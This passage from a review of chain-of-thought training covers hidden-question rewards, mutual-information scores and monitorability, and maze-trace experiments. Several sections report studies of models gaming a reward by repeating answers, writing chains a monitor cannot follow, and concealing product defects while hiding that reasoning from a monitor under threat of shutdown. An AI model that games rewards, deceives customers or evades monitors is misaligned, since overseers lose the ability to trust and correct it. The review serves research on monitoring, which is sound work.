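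| "Find the missing side, then add all three." | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| "This is a well-known triangle." | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| "The perimeter is 30. Right triangles have many useful properties." | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Hiding the question removes nearly all the value of the plan and the empty remark, because the reader no longer has the numbers. The chain that states the answer and adds filler keeps its full value. A chain must therefore contain the answer or enough information to derive it, but it doesn't have to contain the derivation.

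Viteri and colleagues argue that hard problems create that pressure, because the model can't have solved them by the time it finishes reading the question. This argument doesn't apply to questions the model can answer immediately.

A model could also copy the question into the chain and leave the reader to work out the answer. A length limit restricts this. In one task, the model read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article and wrote at most 50 before predicting the next 100, so the chain was too short to hold either passage in full. In the question-answering tasks, the limit was 50 to 150 tokens, which leaves ample room for a short answer and sometimes for the question too.

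A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 keeps chains near those of the starting model. That weight is a hundred times the one used in much other answer-likelihood work, although weights on differently scaled rewards aren't strictly comparable. Here the program rescales rewards to a standard deviation of one. If those scores are treated as fixed, a chain that scores one standard deviation above another would still be more common at the optimum, unless the starting model assigned it a probability about 22,000 times lower (e^10). Even this penalty therefore leaves room for modest drift.

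Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with a copy trained with the question visible. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and SVAMP of short arithmetic word problems. The addition task is to add fifteen numbers.

| Task | Untrained | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
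| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Addition | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average. Nearly all of the drop came from GSM8K and MMLU, and the other differences are within the margin of error.

The gains over the untrained model probably overstate the improvement in reasoning. The untrained model scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so part of what it learned in training must have been an unfamiliar format. In one GSM8K example, the model has to work out how much more a 120-pound frog weighs than one a tenth as heavy. The untrained model's chain stops after setting up the equation 10x = 120, apparently because it reached the 100-token limit. The trained model's chain restates the facts, divides 120 by 10, subtracts 12 from 120 and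 ends with 108.

That chain is easy to follow. So is the trained model's chain on an addition problem, which keeps a running total and reaches the correct sum, 761. It then continues, "Spoiler: to solve the problem, just add continuously", and breaks off. The reward does little to discourage this leftover text because the reader can still find 761.

Results also depended on the model and the answer term. Qwen3 4B's accuracy rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on addition. For Llama, removing the answer term reduced accuracy from 98% to 81% on addition and from 55.5% to 46.6% on MMLU, but raised it to 62.2% on GSM8K. The six-point drop on GSM8K from hiding the question may therefore be partly due to the answer term, although Viteri and colleagues report no matching run with the question visible.

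### Damaged chains and other readers

Viteri and colleagues tested whether the models relied on their chains by deleting random tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting text from either end, at five levels of severity. They compared how much accuracy each model lost. The table gives the extra loss, in percentage points, for the model that could not see the question.

| Task | All kinds of damage | Cut from the front | Cut from the back |
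|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +25.0 | +43.9 | +6.9 |
| SVAMP | +11.2 | +4.6 | +7.6 |
| GSM8K | +5.3 | +4.4 | +10.5 |
| MMLU | +4.4 | −0.1 | +3.8 |
| Addition | −1.5 | −1.6 | +0.1 |

On Wikipedia text, the extra loss in log-probability rose from 0.24 nats at the mildest damage to 0.98 at the most severe. Viteri and colleagues conclude that hiding the question makes the model depend more on its chain. This is true, but the comparison partly guarantees it, because only a model that sees the question can fall back on it when the chain is ruined. The test doesn't show that the chains contain more reasoning. A fairer comparison would give both models' chains to a reader that can't see the question.

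Addition is the exception. Both models started at about 98% accuracy, and replacing a fifth of the characters made each lose roughly half of its correct answers. The model that could see the question lost slightly more, possibly because the garbled sums contradicted the numbers in the question. This supports the view that a model uses its chain when the task requires one, whether or not it can see the question.

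The effect is largest on ARC-Challenge, but the pattern of damage there is less encouraging. Removing the front of the chain hurt far more than removing the back, as one would expect if many of those 50-token chains name the answer early and then add filler. GSM8K shows the opposite pattern, which fits a calculation that ends in its result. This explanation is only inferred from averages, and the three chains that Viteri and colleagues print come from other tasks. Still, naming the answer early is the shortcut one would expect from the triangle table when a model can answer a question at once.

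Other models also benefit from the chains, which is evidence against a private code. Averaged over three runs, the scores that Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 gave Llama's GSM8K chains rose during training, along with Llama's own. On Wikipedia text, Mistral's chains also became more useful to Llama. But even GPT-2 can get 108 from the last line of the frog chain, so these scores are weak evidence about the reasoning before that line.

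Viteri and colleagues say the constraint makes the chain sufficient for the answer but doesn't ensure that it reflects the model's computation, since the model could work out the answer while reading the question and write a justification afterward. They consider that unlikely given the penalty and the length limit, but don't claim full faithfulness. They leave studies with human readers to future work, so nobody has yet measured whether people find these chains easier to follow.

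### Scoring the model's own answers

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward the mutual information between a model's chains and its own answers, I(O;Z|X), where X is the question, Z is the chain and O is the model's output. This measures how much knowing the chain reduces uncertainty about the model's answer to a given question. The mutual information between the chain and a reference answer would be zero, because the reference answer doesn't vary once the question is fixed.

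Their program draws K = 16 chains for a question, each followed by an output. For chain z_i and output o_i, the score is

Î_i = log p(o_i|x,z_i) − log [ (1/K) Σ_k p(o_i|x,z_k) ]

The first term is the log-probability of the output after its own chain. The second is the logarithm of its average probability after all the chains in the group. An output that is equally probable after every chain scores zero.

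If the reference answer replaced o_i, the second term would be the same for every chain, and the score would rank chains the same way the log-probability reward does. The table shows the difference for a group of three chains for the triangle problem. The model answers 30 after the first and third chains, and 17 after the second. The invented probabilities of "17 cm" after the three chains are 0.01, 0.95 and 0.10.

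| Chain | Log-probability reward | The same, minus the group term | Mutual-information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The third side is 13, and 5 + 12 + 13 = 30." | −0.04 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| "5 + 12 = 17." | −3.91 | −3.21 | +0.99 |
| "This is a well-known triangle." | −0.69 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The first two columns differ by a constant. In the last column, the wrong chain scores highest because it leads clearly to an answer that the other chains make improbable. The score rewards a chain for matching what the model does, whether or not the model is right. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what the model will do, but correctness has to be rewarded separately, so Anwar and colleagues add the score to a reward for completing the task.

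The score also doesn't distinguish between chains when the model always gives the same answer. If it answers 30 with equal confidence after every chain, a full derivation and an empty remark both score zero.

### Why information may not help an outside reader

Suppose a monitor (a person or a model that checks chains) wants to know C, some property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. If C depends only on the prompt and the output, the information in the chain splits into two parts:

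I(O;Z|X) = I(C;Z|X) + I(O;Z|C,X)

The first part is information about the property, and the second is information about everything else in the output. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the chain can raise the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 I(C;Z|X)), compared with reading the prompt alone. A monitor can therefore gain from the chain only if the chain carries information about the output, because otherwise both parts are zero.

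Positive mutual information between the chain and the output isn't sufficient, because all of it may fall in the second part. For example, a chain that settles only the program's variable names has positive mutual information with the output but doesn't help this monitor detect cheating.

Real monitors fall short of the best possible one for two further reasons. A monitor may wrongly predict which output will follow a chain, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. It may also judge the output wrongly even when it knows what the output will be, which they call elicitation error. A private code makes the information gap large, but the mutual-information score doesn't penalize it, because the score uses the model's own probabilities and the model can read its own code. Anwar and colleagues suggest using another model's probabilities instead, which would penalize a code that the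 other model can't decode. They expect this to complicate estimation and training, and they did not test it.

In experiments that rewarded models for evading a monitor, adding the score usually kept chains more informative and reduced cheating, but in one run with the score, the model wrote text that the monitor could not follow.

### Whether the chain copies the output

The simplest way to make a chain informative about an output is to write the output into it. Anwar and colleagues tested how readily a model would do this by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA questions with three prompts. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of the chains contained the answer at least twice. The share was 55.1% when the prompt told the model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and 26.0% when the prompt described the estimator and how to exploit it. Under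 the ordinary prompt, a model trained for correct answers did so in 0.6% of its chains.

They emphasize that a model judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of responses and that the mutual-information estimate differed little between prompts. Part of the reason may be that each chain is compared with others in its group, so repeating the answer gains almost no reward if the other chains also lead to it. To benefit, the model would also have to make its answers vary, and a check on the variety of its outputs found no sign of that. Still, repetition rose 14-fold after a hint in the prompt, which shows how easily the chains shift toward repeating the answer.

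Copying also became common in one task without such a hint, in which the model translated theorems into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. When the reward included the mutual-information score, 53% of the model's chains contained the complete final output, compared with none for a model trained on an accurate measure of success. Anwar and colleagues interpret this as drafting, because the copied text typically ended about four fifths of the way through the chain and the model sometimes revised it. When they deleted the copied passages, a monitor's accuracy stayed at about 51%, but we can learn little from this because its accuracy was already close to chance.

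### Repairing compressed chains

In the follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues train on mutual information alone, with no reward for right answers. They cap scores within each group at the 75th percentile, so the model gains nothing by improving chains that are already informative. The mutual-information update acts only on the chain, and a separate constraint keeps the reader's responses to each chain near their original values, which discourages private codes.

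They first deliberately damaged GPT-OSS-120B's chains by training it for 200 steps on a correctness reward with a penalty for long responses. The penalty applied only when every response in the group was correct. This training shortened the median chain by roughly two thirds. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then rated each chain on Emmons and colleagues' 0-to-4 scales for legibility and coverage (whether all the necessary steps are there). The combined score, which is the square root of the two ratings' product, fell from 3.794 to 3.480 on GPQA-Diamond.

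Training on mutual information then recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. On MMLU-Pro it recovered 42.4% and kept 82.2%, and on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, it recovered 23.6% and kept 72.5%. Accuracy also partly recovered. On GPQA-Diamond it rose from 44.3% to 46.6%, compared with 50.4% before compression.

The recovered 56.3% of the loss is only 0.18 points on a four-point scale, and much of that might also have come from compressing less. After 100 steps of compression, the model's median chain was about as long as the repaired model's (315 and 311 tokens in a separate test on GPQA questions), and its chains scored 3.617. By the same formula, stopping there would have recovered 44% of the loss and kept about 81% of the savings. The objective itself therefore seems to have contributed closer to 13 percentage points than 56 on these questions.

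The judge's scores aren't entirely stable either. The comparison of capped and uncapped scores favors capping in every case, but the repaired model scores 3.465 on GPQA-Diamond there, slightly below the compressed model's figure. The two sets of ratings presumably come from different judging runs.

A test that used other models as readers is more persuasive. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on three collections of harmful requests, without damaging its chains first. Two other models then read part of each chain and predicted whether the response would be safe. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the rates for safe and unsafe responses, rose by 3 to 11 points across the three collections. The training therefore added at least some information that other models could use.

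A chain can become more informative about a model's behavior in two ways. In what Anwar and colleagues call revelation, the model behaves as before but writes a chain that shows what it is doing. In what they call replacement, the model shifts to different behavior that comes with a more informative chain. Only revelation makes the model more open about what it was already doing. The share of unsafe responses also fell on two of the three collections, for example from 25.7% to 19.0%, so replacement probably accounts for part of the gain.

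### Expert chains and added rewards

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies for chains that had stopped affecting answers during training with a correctness reward. Both remedies use the researchers' measures of causal importance (how much the answer changes when the chain is cut short) and sufficiency (whether a second model gives the same answer with and without the question).

The first remedy is a little supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. A stronger model, o3-mini, wrote out solutions for the eight low-scoring tasks mentioned earlier, as if teaching a student. Qwen2.5-3B learned to imitate those chains, without the final answers, and was then trained on the correctness reward. The table gives approximate values at the end of reinforcement learning.

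| Expert chains | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off at about 30% without expert chains and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. On the matrix task, the model now wrote out each intermediate matrix. Because even two examples made a difference, the model may already have been able to write useful chains but rarely did so. The reward could reinforce them once they appeared often enough.

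The second remedy needs no expert. Yu and colleagues add one of the two measures to the reward, either correctness + α · sufficiency or correctness + β · causal importance. To save computation, they cut the chain at ten points instead of after every token. A weight of 1 worked best for both α and β. Each added reward raised the measure it was based on and usually the other one too, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the correctness reward alone. On tasks where the model's accuracy started near zero, the added rewards did not reliably help it solve more problems.

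A sufficiency reward gives the model an incentive to repeat the question in its chain, since the second model could then solve the problem itself. Yu and colleagues checked for this by deleting paraphrases of the question as well as the answer before scoring, and sufficiency still rose. The same loophole exists when a developer hides the question from the reader, and a similar check would show how much of the result depends on repeating the question.

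The causal-importance reward has a different weakness, which is that it penalizes a model for checking its work after reaching a result. At a weight of 1, the three checking steps in the earlier triangle example would reduce the reward by 0.11, about a ninth of the value of a right answer. Training could lead the model to drop the checks or delay the result.

Both remedies should carry over from the correctness reward to the probability reward. With the log-probability reward, a weight of 1 on causal importance would have less influence, because raising the answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.96 adds 3.9 nats to the reward, while causal importance can never exceed 0.69.

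### What each method aimed at and what it measured

| Method | Legibility | Faithfulness | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden question | Indirect aim, through the KL penalty; tested only on other models | Not measured | Aim; measured by damaging chains | Aim; measured by accuracy without the question |
| Mutual information | Protected by the reader constraint in the follow-up; rated by a model judge | Not measured | Aim; measured by restarting from partial chains | Not an aim; the judge rated coverage |
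| Expert chains first | Possible by-product of imitation | Not measured | Measured | Measured |
| Added rewards | Not an aim | Not measured | Aim and measured | Aim and measured |

Mutual information counts as a measure of causal importance because its estimator replaces the chain with others for the same question and records how the output's probability changes. The separate test of causal importance gave weak results. On GPQA-Diamond, the share of compressed chains with at least one passage that clearly changed the answer rose from 37.4% to 41.9%, but the margins of error overlap widely.

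These methods have shown little improvement in legibility, partly because there was little room for it. In the first mutual-information experiments, the judge rated legibility at about 3.95 or higher out of 4 under every combination of rewards, including the task reward alone. Almost all of the improvement was in coverage.

None of the four methods rewards a chain for naming what led the model to its answer. For the triangle question with the mistaken note, a chain might read "The third side is 13 cm. Together the sides make 32 cm." A person can read it. A reader without the question can recover 32 from it, and would give a different answer if someone altered that number. The chain also predicts the model's answer exactly. It could therefore do well on every property in the table except faithfulness, which it lacks because it never mentions the note.

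One experiment by Anwar and colleagues came close to testing this. They gave GPT-OSS-20B ethical dilemmas with two possible verdicts and a cue that favored verdict B. After training on mutual information, the share of chains with a passage that changed the answer rose from 24% to 32%, again with overlapping margins. The model chose B about as often as before. The share of such chains measures whether the written reasoning affected the verdict, but a chain could count toward it without mentioning the cue.

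## What the latent-variable view implies for reading chains as explanations

A chain that arrives at 32 without mentioning the mistaken note doesn't explain why the model gave that answer. But "why" has several meanings, and answer-likelihood training addresses only one of them.

### Three questions about one answer

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which chain would make this answer likely? | The posterior over chains, p(z given x and y) |
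| Which text did the model condition on in this run? | The transcript of the run |
| Why does the model tend to answer this way? | Tests of how its answers change when someone alters the question or the chain |

In the latent-variable view, the training update weights each chain by its posterior probability, so it favors chains that make the answer likely. The posterior is a distribution over possible chains and doesn't identify which one the model wrote in a particular run. In the triangle example, the derivation had a posterior probability of 0.82 and the remark "This is a well-known triangle" had 0.17. If the model wrote the remark in one run and then answered 30, an explanation that cited the most probable chain would describe a calculation the model didn't write in that run.

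The training posterior is also conditioned on the reference answer, which may not be the answer the model gave. If the reference answer is 30 and the model answered 17, the posterior shows which chains lead to 30, not how the model got to 17. Running the model many times and keeping the chains that end in 17 is an easy way to sample from the posterior for 17, but only the transcript shows what the model wrote in the run in question.

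People who ask for an explanation usually want to know what happened in one case or how the model behaves in general. If a bank uses a model to refuse someone a loan, the applicant wants to know what decided the application, and a regulator wants to know whether the model would refuse similar applicants and what would change its answer. An argument that makes refusal likely would not satisfy either of them.

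### What the originators of the latent-variable view claimed

Phan and colleagues say that language models solve problems "more accurately and interpretably" when they work step by step. They define a rationale as text describing a sequence of reasoning steps that leads to an answer. Their motivation is that a model seems to generate correct steps more easily than it generates the final answer directly. They say a good rationale should leave no ambiguity about the correct answer. A chain that merely copied 30 from a note would meet this standard, because the standard concerns how well the chain settles the answer.

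Hu and colleagues use terms that sound more explanatory, treating the question as a cause, the answer as an effect, and the chain as a "mechanism". But in the story about the hungry cat, "She ate a mouse" explains why the cat is no longer hungry, not why a language model would write that ending. In another example, the text is "A deeply moving storyline", the answer is "Subjective", and the chain is "This review expresses personal feelings". The chain gives a good reason for the label even if a model chose the label another way, such as by counting adjectives.

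A chain of this kind can explain why an answer is right without explaining why the model gave it. Hu and colleagues justify the latent variable by its usefulness for prediction when the answer is hard to predict directly but the chain breaks the problem into easier steps. Phan and colleagues claim some gain in interpretability, but their definition of a good rationale doesn't require it to describe the model's own computation. Treating a trained chain as a description of that computation requires an assumption that isn't part of the latent-variable view.

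### Two models with the same answer probabilities

An invented example shows how different the answers to the three questions can be. Two models are asked whether 3 divides 36, and the reference answer is yes. Each model writes one of two chains. One chain adds the digits, which is a sound test, while the other looks only at the last digit, which is not.

| Chain | Model A writes it | Model B writes it | "Yes" after it, in both models |
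|---|---|---|---|
| "3 + 6 = 9, which 3 divides, so yes." | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| "36 ends in 6, which 3 divides, so yes." | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Both models answer yes with an overall probability of 0.95, and every answer-likelihood objective in use gives them the same score on this question. Because the two chains predict the answer equally well, each model's posterior over chains equals its prior.

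Suppose that both models happen to add the digits and answer yes. The transcripts are identical, and each accurately records the text that the model conditioned on. But the transcript is a good guide to how Model A usually works and a poor guide to how Model B does. If each model keeps its usual mix of methods and follows its chain 95% of the time, then in 86% of runs Model A correctly answers that 3 does not divide 46, compared with 14% for Model B.

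Reading more chains would expose Model B, since about 18 in every 20 would use the last digit, but not a Model C that writes exactly what Model A writes and has memorized which numbers below 100 are multiples of 3. After either chain, Model C also answers yes with probability 0.95, so the two models produce the same transcripts equally often on this question. To tell them apart, someone has to alter a chain, for example to "3 + 6 = 10, which 3 does not divide, so no." Model A would then usually answer no, and Model C would still answer yes. Likelihood training never includes this comparison, because neither model writes that chain.

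### The case against reading chains as explanations

Model C is possible because the question can affect the answer without going through the chain. In their information-theoretic paper, Anwar and colleagues show this in a diagram with arrows from the prompt to the chain and from both to the output. A transcript shows the chain's text, but not how much the prompt influenced the answer directly. They also note that a chain can have positive mutual information with the output even when it only justifies the answer after the fact or quotes part of it. A statistical link between chain and answer is therefore weak evidence that the written reasoning produced the answer.

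Answer-likelihood training also doesn't determine what the words in a chain mean. The likelihood depends only on the sum over chains, so it stays the same if two words swap meanings both when the model writes the chain and when it reads the chain to produce an answer.

Barez and colleagues argue more broadly that current chains can be misleading and are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". In a sentence that Gerwitz (2025) quotes, they write that chains often diverge from "the true hidden computations that drive a model's predictions". They judge a chain by whether it reflects the model's computation, so even a perfect record of the text that the model conditioned on would fall short. By that standard their objection is sound, because no answer-likelihood objective compares the chain with anything inside the network.

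Part of their evidence comes from models that used a suggested answer without acknowledging it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues instead that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The triangle question shows how both sides could be right about different cases. Suppose a note gives the correct total, 30, and the model adds the sides correctly without mentioning the note. If deleting the note wouldn't change the answer but altering the sum in the chain would, the chain leaves out nothing that mattered. If the note says 32 and deleting it would change the answer, a chain that doesn't mention it leaves out a cause of the answer. A reader can't tell which case applies just from seeing that the chain doesn't mention the note.

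### The case for reading them

In many latent-variable models, the latent quantity exists only as an inference. A statistician who sorts shoppers into hidden types works out each type from the purchases, and nothing in the shopper has to correspond to it. A reasoning chain is different because the model writes it first and then computes the answer with that text as input. (Chains that a model writes with the answer already in its prompt lose this advantage.)

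*State over Tokens* describes how a language model computes each token in a separate cycle, with no memory between cycles beyond what it can recompute from the text, so a process that takes many cycles has to keep its state in the input tokens. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) use almost the same fact to criticize DeepSeek's report of an "aha" moment in R1's chains. They see no sudden inner change for the word to express, because the computation after "aha" differs from the one before only in having one more token to read.

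These arguments are compatible. The word "aha" is an input to everything the model writes after it, as is "the third side is 13", even though writing "aha" isn't evidence of a realization. The transcript therefore contains all the text the model conditioned on. People can also edit that text and rerun the model to study its tendencies, which they can't do with an inferred latent variable.

How much the text helps a person depends on whether the model uses its words in their ordinary sense. *State over Tokens* distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry the state, from reasoning text, which is the same tokens read as English. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) illustrates the difference with tasks such as multiplication. The researchers kept only the numbers and symbols in the chains and concluded that intermediate results matter more than complete sentences. They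 also replaced written numbers with special tokens that each stood for a whole number. This worked better than the ordinary chain for multiplying two five-digit numbers, but worse on other problems with larger numbers to store. A reader may thus learn little about the model from the sentences around a calculation, while the numbers in it are closer to what the model uses.

Pretraining gives a further reason to read the words at face value. A pretrained model starts out using words with roughly their ordinary meanings, and it keeps those meanings unless later training changes them. This reason becomes weaker as training goes on. It also doesn't apply to a model that learns its vocabulary from scratch, which matters for the best-known experiments on meaningless chains.

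### Training on traces from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) uses chains that a program can check line by line. The tasks are mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, solved with the search algorithm A*, which explores cells in order of the estimated length of a path through them to the goal. The algorithm prints a line whenever it adds a cell to its list of candidates or finishes with one. This trace is the chain, and the path to the goal is the answer. A checker replays each trace and rejects it if any step breaks the rules of the search, for example by entering a wall.

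The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they started from random weights. Each learned by imitation from 500,000 mazes. Some trained on the correct trace for each maze, while others trained on a swapped trace from a proper search of a different maze, followed by the correct path for the given maze.

The table shows results for two kinds of training maze, one without loops and one with randomly placed walls. The last column gives accuracy on cave-like mazes, which no model had trained on.

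| Training data | Solved, same kind of maze | Correct answers with a valid trace | Solved, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes, no traces | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Loop-free mazes, correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0.0% | 95.4% |

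On loop-free mazes, training with traces of the wrong maze helped as much as training with correct traces. On mazes with random walls, the wrong-maze traces helped far more, and they also did better in a second run from different starting weights (86.8% against 64.9%). A gain in accuracy from training with chains is therefore not evidence that the chains contain relevant reasoning.

The reason for the gain is less clear. For a given maze, a swapped trace carries no information about the right path, so the model can't have learned to read the path from it. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. In smaller runs that mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy first fell as the share of swapped traces rose, then recovered as the data became mostly swapped.

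Alternatively, a swapped trace might still teach the model which cells are neighbors and how a search proceeds, because it is a proper search of some maze. A model that sees only paths has to learn this from much less text. The traces would then have helped during training, but their content might have no effect when the model answers. Comparing the training sets can't distinguish these explanations, but editing or deleting the trace before the model writes its path would help.

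The traces of models that learned from correct traces are more like the chains people want to interpret, and most of these models' correct answers followed valid traces. But in about 8% of the loop-free model's responses across five kinds of maze, the trace obeyed the rules of the search and led to one path while the model gave another. Correct answers were also less likely to come with valid traces on harder mazes. For a model trained on 50,000 loop-free mazes, the share that did fell from 88% on mazes like those in training to 52% on the hardest mazes, while accuracy fell from 68% to 16%.

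Valmeekam and colleagues then continued training with a correctness reward. For the model trained on correct traces in mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On loop-free mazes, that share stayed at about 97% to 98% as accuracy rose to 89.6%. The reward does not depend on whether the trace is valid, so training on it can leave validity unchanged or reduce it.

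Even the length of a trace can mislead someone who takes it as a measure of effort. On mazes like those in training, the loop-free model wrote longer traces when A* needed more steps (a rank correlation of 0.98). On mazes with random walls, the relationship disappeared. On 100 grids with no maze, where the path is trivial, the model solved only five and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

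### What the mazes leave open for large models

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 loop-free mazes with traces written in stock English sentences. They describe these preliminary results as largely consistent with those from the small models, though the figures seem to support a different interpretation.

| Fine-tuning data | Loop-free, as in training | Loop-free, long corridors | Cave-like |
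|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Answers only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Training on swapped traces made the model much more accurate, but so did training on answers alone. Swapped traces beat answers alone on only one of five kinds of maze, the one with random walls, where accuracy was 0.7% rather than 0.2%. Correct traces raised accuracy on long corridors by 21 points over answers alone. For this pretrained model, then, adding traces to the answers sometimes helped a lot when the traces were relevant, but had no clear benefit when they weren't.

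That fits the idea that a pretrained model can use the meanings its words already have, whereas a small model's 944 tokens start with none. But the result comes from one model on one task, and correct traces did worse than answers alone on cave-like mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included mazes, which would explain why answers alone were enough for this model.

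Results on question answering are more mixed. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), fine-tuned language models on traces that broke each question into parts a program could check. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems, and training on incorrect traces didn't necessarily reduce accuracy. Chains from DeepSeek-R1 produced the most accurate models, but people rated them the least interpretable of the kinds tested, with an average of 3.39 out of 5 for interpretability and 4.59 out of 5 for mental effort.

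All of these models learned by imitating supplied traces, and some were then trained with a correctness reward. Answer-likelihood training instead selects among chains that the model writes itself, and it would not make a swapped trace more likely unless the reader learned to use some traces as better clues to the answer than others. The experiments show that a model can answer well after irrelevant text, but they don't show that answer-likelihood training would favor such text.

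### Whether to stop looking for meaning

Kambhampati and colleagues, who include several of the people behind the maze experiments, conclude that researchers should stop assuming that intermediate tokens have a meaning for the user, and stop looking for one. They don't rule out meaningful tokens, but they argue that any readable meaning may be a "fortuitous coincidence" of the human reasoning in the training data, and that training on outcomes could erode it.

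They also limit the claim to what users can learn by reading. It doesn't cover research into how the tokens help the model. It also doesn't cover calls to outside tools, because a tool call commits the model to an action and the tool has to be able to process it. In a user study they cite, people who saw chains or summaries of them became more willing to accept the model's answers, including wrong ones. They advise basing trust on an independent check of the answer.

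That advice works for mazes, where a program can check a path. It is much less useful to the regulator in the loan example, because checking a decision wouldn't reveal what caused it. The applicant's finances may justify a refusal that in fact resulted from a forbidden characteristic. When the cause matters, an unreliable chain may still be a useful source of hypotheses, provided someone tests them by changing the application and rerunning the model.

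### Chains as representations for more than one reader

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues treat a chain as an intermediate representation, without giving a general verdict on whether chains are explanations. Training shapes the chain, like the patterns of activity inside a network, to help the model produce a high-reward output. A monitor uses the chain for a different task, predicting some property of that output. This works only if training kept the information the monitor needs, in a form the monitor can use.

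The analogy comes from research on transfer, where a network reuses what it learned on one task for another. A study of 26 visual tasks found that representations transferred well between some pairs and badly between others. On this view, it is unsurprising that chains serve one reader well and another badly. For example, Model B's chains let a reader predict its answer about 36, but a chain that happens to add the digits would mislead the same reader about 46.

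One of their experiments shows how much training can change what an outside reader can learn from a chain. GPT-OSS-120B was first trained on invented documents to conceal product defects from customers. The documents also said that a monitor reads the chains and that the model would be shut down if the monitor found reasoning about concealment. This stage applied no reward to the chains, yet the model's strategy became harder to read. The model denied the defect in 55.6% of the cases that had one, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. After training on mutual information, with the constraint on the reader, the model denied defects in 24.5% of cases and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

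These chains were at first poor evidence of what the model would do and then became good evidence, so a chain's usefulness to an outside reader is not guaranteed, but developers don't have to leave it to luck. The failure was deliberately constructed, however, and Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains extend to failures that arise naturally.

The latent-variable view also allows a chain to be meaningful to the model but not to people. In the information-theoretic paper, Anwar and colleagues prove that the information gap disappears if the model serves as its own monitor, since it then interprets the chain just as it does when it answers. They use this to explain Stickland and Korbak's finding that a model trained to hide information in its chains is best monitored by itself. Such a monitor could still misjudge the output, and it would predict the answer rather than explain it.
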